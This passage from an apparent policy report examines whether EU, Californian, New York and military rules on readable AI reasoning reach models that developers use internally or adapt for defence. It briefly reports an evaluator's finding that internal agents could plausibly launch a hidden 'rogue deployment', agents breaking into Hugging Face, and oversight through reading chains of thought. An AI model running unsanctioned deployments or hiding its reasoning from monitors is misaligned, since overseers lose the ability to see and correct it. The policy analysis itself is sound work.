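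The delay also means that South Korea, instead of the EU, will be the first to gain experience with rules for high-risk systems. South Korea's duties for what it calls high-impact systems, including the duty to explain results, have applied since January 2026, while the EU's high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Before then, European regulators will be able to ask the South Korean government whether companies can explain what their systems do.

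## AI systems used only inside the company that built them

The Brussels effect usually begins with something a company sells, whether the rule then spreads through companies' choices or through foreign laws. But AI developers also use some systems only inside the company, for example to write its software or to help design its next model. This is called *internal deployment*. The EU has little power over these systems because its strongest threat is to cut a company off from European customers, and an internal system has no customers.

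Internal use also doesn't meet Bradford's condition that the target of a rule can't easily move out of reach. A developer in San Francisco could let all its staff use a research agent except those in Dublin and Paris. It would then have no compliant European version to extend to other countries.

### What developers do with unreleased models

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For its *Progress Report* (2026) on catastrophic risks, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them. According to the report, AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

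Much of the internal work is AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) collects company leaders' 2025 statements about it. Dario Amodei said AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code and that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Google DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, has already improved the training of the Gemini models it runs on.

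Other internal systems handle personal data. Elon Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show people. Users see the results but never interact with the system.

Companies often configure their internal AI systems differently from the ones they sell. Researchers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Internal agents may also have permission to change the company's code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can't do any of these things on the developer's servers. An engineer supervising one of these agents therefore has more need to understand its plan than most customers do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were OpenAI's own, not a customer's.

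Some internal use is temporary. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A company could also keep its best model to itself indefinitely if the model's help with research were worth more than the revenue from selling it.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. It applies when a company *places on the market* an AI system or a general-purpose model, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. It also applies when a company *puts into service* a system, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The AI Omnibus did not change this wording in July 2026, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

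An AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is the model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface or tools.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four ways to read Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope, as covering internal systems:

- A provider that gives its staff in the EU access to a system supplies it for the provider's own use there, and so puts it into service. It doesn't matter where the provider has its head office.
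- A provider that uses a system in its own business places it on the market, because "commercial activity" doesn't have to mean a sale.
- A company using a system in the EU is a deployer, since the Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority. This could include the Paris office of an American developer.
- A developer may run a system entirely outside the EU and send the results to its European staff. The Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

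The argument based on own use is the strongest because it follows the wording of the definition. Pistillo has doubts about the argument based on commercial activity, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would erase most of the difference between the Act's two terms.

For a research agent, though, winning any of these arguments would achieve little by itself. The Act has few requirements for systems outside its high-risk and transparency categories. According to the European Commission, the estimate when it was preparing its proposal was that 85% of AI systems would face none. A developer that used an internal tool to screen job applicants in Dublin would be running a high-risk system, but an agent that designs training experiments isn't on the high-risk list. The duties that could affect the agent's reasoning apply to the most capable models, so what matters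 is whether the Act covers the model.

### Whether it covers the model

The text of Article 2(1) favours the developer because it mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market, while for systems it also mentions putting them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

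Pistillo mainly replies by citing Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Serious internal use nearly always involves this step, since a model can't do research until someone connects it to code, data and computing power. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would strangely cover a developer's in-house tools if they ran on narrow, less capable models but would not cover its most powerful models.

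Recital 97 of the EU AI Act also states that the duties on models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This order suggests that the exemption isn't meant for the most capable models, although a developer could reply that no obligations are "relevant" until a model is on the market.

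Neither side can rely on this recital alone. The exemption appears only there, and so does the rule that building a model into a system places it on the market. As Pistillo notes, the EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law but doesn't let them override its articles.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. In its answers to common questions, the Commission wrote that internal use counts "at least if" one of these conditions holds, which leaves room for a wider reading. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

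Under this test, Musk's system for choosing posts would probably be covered because of its effect on users. Research agents are harder to classify. If AI writes most of the code for a company's next commercial model, the company would struggle to argue that this work isn't essential to its products. But an agent that explores designs the company may never use might not be covered.

### The research exemptions

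Even if the EU AI Act covers internal use in principle, two exemptions might apply to a research agent. One is Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models specifically built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but one of its recitals contrasts it with research aimed at products.

To separate scientific research from product development, Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while testing a production process in a pilot plant is product development. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Using agents to find faster ways of training the next commercial model would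 be product development, so the exemption would not apply.

The analogy has problems, some of which Pistillo raises himself. Science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the GDPR treats privately funded research as scientific. A discovery made out of curiosity may end up in a product. The word "sole" is a firmer basis for excluding most research agents from the exemption. If a general-purpose model also drafts contracts for the legal department, or will go on sale in six months, its developer didn't build it only for science.

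Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development *on* a system before the provider sells it or puts it into service. It doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions or research that the system does for its owner. It is hard to tell when testing ends, because a model can go from occasional experiments to daily use without anyone announcing the change.

The Act probably covers a model with systemic risk that staff in the EU use for commercial AI research. The case for coverage is much weaker if nobody in the EU uses the model or its output, and a developer can usually make sure that nobody there does.

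Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised some of these questions in spring 2026. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS found it unclear whether the Act would apply to a model blocked in the EU, even if someone used it to break into computers there. CMS also thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for testing. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that in May a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

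By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join the programme, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic chose to give this first EU body access before August, at a time when the Commission had no power to demand it.

### Which duties begin before a model is sold

Even if EU law covered a model used only inside the company, some duties would begin later than others. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with the large initial training run. Under the Code of Practice, some duties apply throughout that life and others begin when the model is sold.

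| Duty on a model with systemic risk | When it applies | Connection with readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Whole life | Only if the developer's safeguards depend on it |
| Continue development or use only if the risks are acceptable | Whole life | Same |
| Report serious incidents | Whole life | None |
| Send the AI Office a Model Report | From placing on the market | Covers a loss of legibility that affects safeguards |
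| Give outside evaluators access | Once the model is on the market | Includes chains of thought, if available |

The duties that deal directly with reasoning therefore apply last. A developer could use a model internally for a year, watch its reasoning become unreadable, and not have to tell the AI Office until it put the model on sale. It would still have to judge whether the risks were acceptable, and if it relied on a monitor that read the reasoning, it should take the loss of readability into account. However, Kwon and Casper found that for models used only inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the developer's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

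These duties before sale also apply only if the Act covers the model. If a company plans to sell a model in the EU, the duties apply from the start of training. If it never plans to, whether they apply depends on the arguments about internal use.

The AI Office should at least find out that large models exist. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, and under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main training run starts. In the notice, the provider states how much computing it expects to use and how it worked this out, but it doesn't have to describe how the model reasons.

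### Fixed checks on systems that keep changing

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with two American state laws and a federal bill, and found three gaps in how these measures deal with internal use. One gap is unclear scope, as seen in the arguments over the Act. The other two would remain even if a court settled the scope.

Transparency rules require checks at set moments, but internal systems change all the time. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable because customers build products on it. Staff can retrain an internal model on the company's own code every week, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants, and each change may look minor on its own.

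Davies and Bearman propose a readability score from 0 to 4. If an internal model started the year at 3.8 and lost 0.02 with each weekly update, nobody would call any single change material, but the score would be below 2.8 by the end of the year. The Code improves on a fixed timetable by requiring a developer to update its Model Report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. But the developer decides when that point has come, and the report exists only for models on the market.

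The other gap is that regulators don't know which AI systems companies run internally. Customers, researchers and journalists notice when a company changes a product, but nobody outside the company sees a change to an internal system. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator can't show that the law applies without knowing what a system is and how the company uses it, but often can't demand that information until it has shown that the law applies. Regulators in some other industries get access earlier. American nuclear inspectors work on site at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial plans before they test a drug on people.

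The Code narrows this gap a little. A Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office can learn about some internal work this way from a company that wants to sell its model, though only after much of that work is done. METR's review is a more hopeful precedent, since four competing companies showed an outsider their internal models when no law required it.

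### When internal and sold models share a training run

One counterargument is that companies don't build their internal models from scratch. If a model for sale and one for internal use come from the same training run, a rule about training should apply to both.

The Commission's interpretation of the Act supports this because it treats every version that a provider makes from the same large training run as one model. Once a company sells one version in the EU, its helpful-only version for researchers is legally part of the same model, and the duty to assess and reduce risks applies to it too. This is a stronger basis for covering internal use than Recital 97, but it doesn't cover a model from a new training run, which counts as a new model and is usually the one that researchers most want to use.

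The commercial argument depends on costs. Suppose the EU required AI agents sold there to write down their important reasoning, and a developer could ensure this only during initial training. For the invented company with a 5% loss of sales, selling the readable model everywhere would cost €1.01 billion a year, while a second training run every year would cost €2 billion. The company would therefore train one model, and its own researchers would presumably use it too.

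Suppose the company also spends €10 billion a year on research, and an unreadable model would make that research 5% more productive, a gain worth €500 million. The readable model then costs the company €1.51 billion in lost sales, compliance and lost research, still less than a second run. If the gain is 10%, the cost rises to €2.01 billion and the company pays for the second run.

Once a company has an unreadable model for its researchers, it can also sell that model outside Europe. Internal use could therefore undo a de facto Brussels effect that would have held if the company had considered only its customers. The gain from AI research is likely to grow as models take over more of the work.

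The reply fails completely if the hypothetical company can make its model's reasoning readable in later training, for about €50 million. The company would then already be selling a version with unreadable reasoning outside Europe, and its researchers could use that version at no extra cost. Helpful-only models are evidence that developers are willing to keep separate internal versions when the difference is cheap to make.

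Timing is a further weakness. Even where one training run serves both internal use and sale, researchers can use the model for months before the company finishes the version it will sell. If the rule applied only from the sale, it would not cover those months.

### Rules where the developers are based

A government could instead regulate internal use directly. The EU is poorly placed to do this because most of the leading developers are based elsewhere. A European rule requiring internal models to be readable would apply fully to France's Mistral AI and put it at a disadvantage, since an American rival could comply by limiting only what its European offices used.

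California is in a much better position, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their head offices there, and a developer can keep a model out of Dublin more easily than out of its own headquarters. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed in December. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026.

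| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes | Yes |
| Send regulators a confidential summary of those assessments | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
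| Register with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protect staff who raise concerns | Yes, with an anonymous channel | No equivalent |

Both laws apply these duties to large developers and require them to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither defines "extensively", so a developer could argue that a hundred researchers running a model every day were still experimenting. New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model that a company developed and used only in California.

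Neither law requires a model's reasoning to be readable. The closest provision, which appears in both, requires developers to describe how they handle the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. A company that oversees its models by reading their chains of thought would have to consider whether it could still read them, but it is free to choose another method. Regulators would find it hard to check the company's description because they receive summaries without the test results behind them. The public learns even less, because companies must publish reports on individual models only when they offer them to others.

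These laws would still be easy to extend to legibility. California could require the quarterly summaries to include a readability score for each model in extensive internal use, along with the data behind the score. Kwon and Casper suggest asking for underlying evaluation data in general, and the state already has a confidential channel for receiving such data.

A limit on internal models could spread further than a limit on products, because developers build products from internal models. A developer that had to keep its research models' reasoning readable would start each new product from a model with readable reasoning. It might still train the commercial version to reason more tersely, but if the rule had shaped the initial training, undoing its effects would be expensive. Customers in Europe and Asia would then get models with readable reasoning because of a Californian law that covered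 only internal use in California.

The federal government has shown less interest in internal use. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the bill's ban on deploying systems that break its rules would not cover systems used only internally, because it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. The White House's proposed federal framework could also override both state laws.

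The EU could still use its own market as leverage by making the sale of one model depend on how the company runs its others. Kwon and Casper mention a penalty that would bar a company from releasing a system until it shows that its internal use complies. OpenAI or Google could then lose European revenue over what their researchers do in California. This would also be the EU's widest claim of authority over AI companies' conduct abroad, and the United States is already threatening tariffs over much narrower ones.

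## Military and national security systems

The AI Act will apply to an EU bank or hospital that uses a high-risk AI system but not to an army, because EU governments kept defence and national security out of the law. Governments are also the customers for military AI, so a European rule on readable reasoning is unlikely to reach military systems by the usual commercial route. It could still reach some of them through civilian models that developers adapt for military use.

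### What European rules leave out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The exclusion also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU only for these purposes. The Act therefore applies to an American company that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Lyon, but not to one that uses it to send missile warnings to the German army.

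The EU had little choice about excluding military and national security systems from the AI Act. As Almada and Radu point out, the EU, unlike a sovereign state, can legislate only within the powers its members have given it, and the EU treaties leave national security to the members. Recital 24 of the Act, which explains the exclusion, adds that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

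Many systems have both civilian and military uses. Recital 24 sorts them by purpose:

| Example | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells one translation system to hospitals and to an army | Yes, and the company must make the system comply, but the army's own use stays outside the Act |
| An army lends the police a surveillance system that it bought for itself | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |
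| An army buys a civilian planning tool and adapts it | Not to the army's use |

It is less clear whether the exemption covers general-purpose models, because Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. The Commission treats every version from one large training run as the same model, so a government version might carry the duties of Articles 53 and 55 if another version is on sale in Europe. This is an inference from two texts that were not written to be read together, and a developer would contest it.

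Signatories to the Code of Practice must normally send the AI Office their Model Reports in full, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* permits redactions required by any national security law that binds the company, including an American one. Since a Model Report must describe the versions of the model in use, a developer could presumably redact the description of a version it had made for an intelligence agency. It would be harder to justify redacting a loss of legibility in the commercial version, because that information is unlikely to be classified. For reports on serious incidents, the Code mentions only redactions needed to comply with other EU law.

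The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the EU helped to shape, has similar gaps. It excludes matters of national defence, in line with the organisation's founding statute of 1949. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. That condition is vague, and the defence exclusion has no equivalent.

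### Why the market mechanism would fail anyway

Even if EU governments dropped the AI Act's exclusion of military systems and required military AI agents to write out plans that an officer could read, companies would have little reason to offer the same feature to other armed forces.

Civilian customers outside Europe mostly take what a company offers, but a defence ministry writes its own specifications and can reject a product designed around another government's rules. The EU is also a smaller military customer than the United States. American military spending in 2024 was about $997 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, while the European Defence Agency put the EU members' total at €343 billion. Only a small part of either sum went on AI.

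Secrecy weakens the concern for reputation that may have led large websites to extend European privacy rights to Americans. A supplier gets no publicity from a classified product, and outsiders can't compare the version France bought with the one the United States bought.

Suppliers also make separate versions of their products for governments. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers with different safeguards and looser terms of use. It can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for agencies that wanted to run the chatbot in their own cloud. Because these companies have already paid for a second version, they would apply a European requirement to the Defense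 Department's version only if the department liked the result.

Finally, delay matters more in combat. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second, detected 30 kilometres away, arrives in 30 seconds. An operator who reads 240 words a minute needs about 38 seconds to read a 150-word plan. A defence system that waited for him to finish would be useless, and even the time the model took to write the plan might be too long. A commander will also worry that the enemy has not accepted the same delay.

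Much military work is slower than missile defence. An analyst who asks an AI system which of forty buildings is a command post may have all afternoon, and a mistake could kill civilians. In such cases an army might value a readable plan as much as a hospital would. The argument from speed is therefore strong for missile defence but fairly weak for intelligence analysis and planning, the main uses AI companies have publicly acknowledged.

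### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That February, Google had dropped its published pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic's terms still limited the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Department wanted permission for any lawful use.

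The disagreement became public in February 2026. President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had supported intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and did not want to take part in operational decisions. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the Department found a replacement.

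Hegseth made one formal determination on 3 March, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Department relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts and got opposite results.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. She accepted that the Department could choose its own suppliers but found that the government had tried to make a public example of the company for criticising it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that her ruling remained in effect in late September.

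The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI purchases during a war, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation that was under way abroad. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing, according to ABC News, that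 a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them doesn't pose the kind of danger that justifies blacklisting it.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

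OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same weekend that Anthropic's talks collapsed. The contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit depends on the government's rules and could change if the Pentagon changed its policy, whereas Anthropic had set limits of its own.

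As far as the public record shows, neither agreement covers readable reasoning, so any lesson for legibility is an inference. Writing out its plan doesn't make a model refuse orders, so the Pentagon would have less reason to object to this feature than to Anthropic's restrictions. The Pentagon might even want it. The D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, and a customer worried about hidden changes could use reasoning it can inspect. But if the Department asked for a faster model without the feature and the supplier refused, the two would again be fighting over a term that the military considered essential. The majority's answer was that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

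### What a military version may inherit

A requirement on civilian models could reach the armed forces without a defence ministry agreeing to it, because training a frontier model from scratch is so expensive that developers have a reason to adapt the same model for both uses. Claude Gov is publicly known to have different safeguards from Anthropic's civilian models. Anthropic has not published a full account of how it makes Claude Gov, but a company can change safeguards through later training and software, so the two lines probably share their initial training.

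If the military and civilian versions of a model share their initial training, the military version would inherit readable reasoning only where a transparency rule had shaped that training, because a developer could cheaply leave out a later stage. Even then, someone could pay for a separate initial run for the military version.

For the invented company, a second run would cost about €990 million a year more than selling its readable model everywhere. A defence customer that wanted a model without the requirement would have to cover that difference. The contracts of July 2025 were worth far less, at up to $200 million each. A government could still afford the extra cost if it thought such a model could decide a war. The price would be much lower if the company already had an unreadable model for its own researchers.

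European transparency requirements could also affect military systems through open-weight models. In November 2024, a Reuters investigation found that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's Llama to build a tool for military intelligence, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. If Llama had been trained to produce readable reasoning, the Chinese tool would have inherited that property at first, regardless of China's view of European law. Its makers could then have trained it away, and an army has more money and more reason to do so than most people who download a model.

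### Rules that armed forces set for themselves

A defence ministry could demand readable plans from its suppliers. The Anthropic case gives some idea of how far such a demand would spread. Amodei argued that the designation covered Claude only as a direct part of Defense Department contracts, and that a contractor could keep using it for everything else. The news site MeriTalk described contractors' position in the same way after the two courts' first, conflicting decisions in spring 2026. If even a measure that the Pentagon meant to be severe applied only to defence contract work, a purchasing rule on legibility would probably have the same limit, although a contractor might find it easier to use one compliant model throughout the company.

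The EU can attach conditions to money even where it can't regulate. Its European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, doesn't support lethal autonomous weapons that rule out meaningful human control over the choice of human targets. A condition requiring readable plans could work the same way. It would bind only projects that applied for funding, and American and Chinese suppliers mostly don't need the money.

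The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Directive does not ban such weapons, but most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

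Human judgement can come well before a weapon fires. An officer might set an air-defence battery to fire only at fast objects approaching from the sea for the next two hours, and then turn it on. In doing so she uses her judgement about the place, the time and the kind of target, but the battery may then pick each target by a calculation that nobody can follow.

The Directive does require something close to legibility in the controls. The interface must be easy for operators to understand and give them feedback on the system's status, though a screen that showed "tracking", "ready" and "firing" might well be enough. The Department's wider AI principles also call for methods and documentation that its staff can audit, but this concerns how engineers built the system more than why it selected a particular target. The Directive does not cover cyber operations or unarmed platforms, where agents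 based on language models, which have a chain of thought to read, seem most likely to operate.

American policy has spread to other governments independently of the EU. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI that includes a similar commitment to auditable methods, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding, and China hasn't endorsed it. If the Pentagon's policy ever required readable plans, its allies would be the most likely governments to follow, particularly those that want their systems to work with American ones.

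### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first promise would cover a drone choosing which road to watch, while the second would cover only larger actions, such as the opening of an air campaign.

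China's published account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The passage doesn't mention armed forces, and it presents the idea as Xi's proposal without stating that Trump agreed. Of the two accounts, only Bessent's includes a military agreement. More than a week later, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

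A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when the White House stated in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That affirmation covers a single decision, which is clearly defined for both governments.

| Commitment | Form | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Published US policy | Appropriate human judgement over the use of force |
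| European Defence Fund | EU regulation | Meaningful human control over strikes on people, as a condition of funding |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Written White House statement | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Television interview | A human involved in major military operations |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in China's account | Published summary of Xi's remarks | AI always under human control |

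None of these requires a plan that people can read, and a government could comply with all of them using a system whose reasoning nobody understands. For example, an officer might see a vehicle on his screen labelled "troop carrier" with 92% confidence and press "approve", so a human was involved. If the system had mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier because of its length and its route past a barracks, a written explanation might have let him notice the error. But he would need time to read it, and at sixty targets an hour he has one minute for each. A fluent explanation that misstated the system's reasoning could also make him more confident in a wrong answer.

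A system can also be transparent without being under human control. An autonomous weapon could record its reasons in clear English and still fire without human approval. Investigators could usefully learn from the record what had gone wrong, but nobody would have controlled the decision to fire.

So human control and legibility are separate demands, and the first is much easier for rival governments to accept because each can say that it already keeps humans in charge. A promise about how a model reasons would limit what engineers could build, and Bessent, in the same interview, called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On the day of the talks, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

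In September the United States and China agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments could discuss transparency in military AI there, but verification would be the hardest subject. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone's software records the reasons for its decisions, and an update could remove that feature the day after an inspection.
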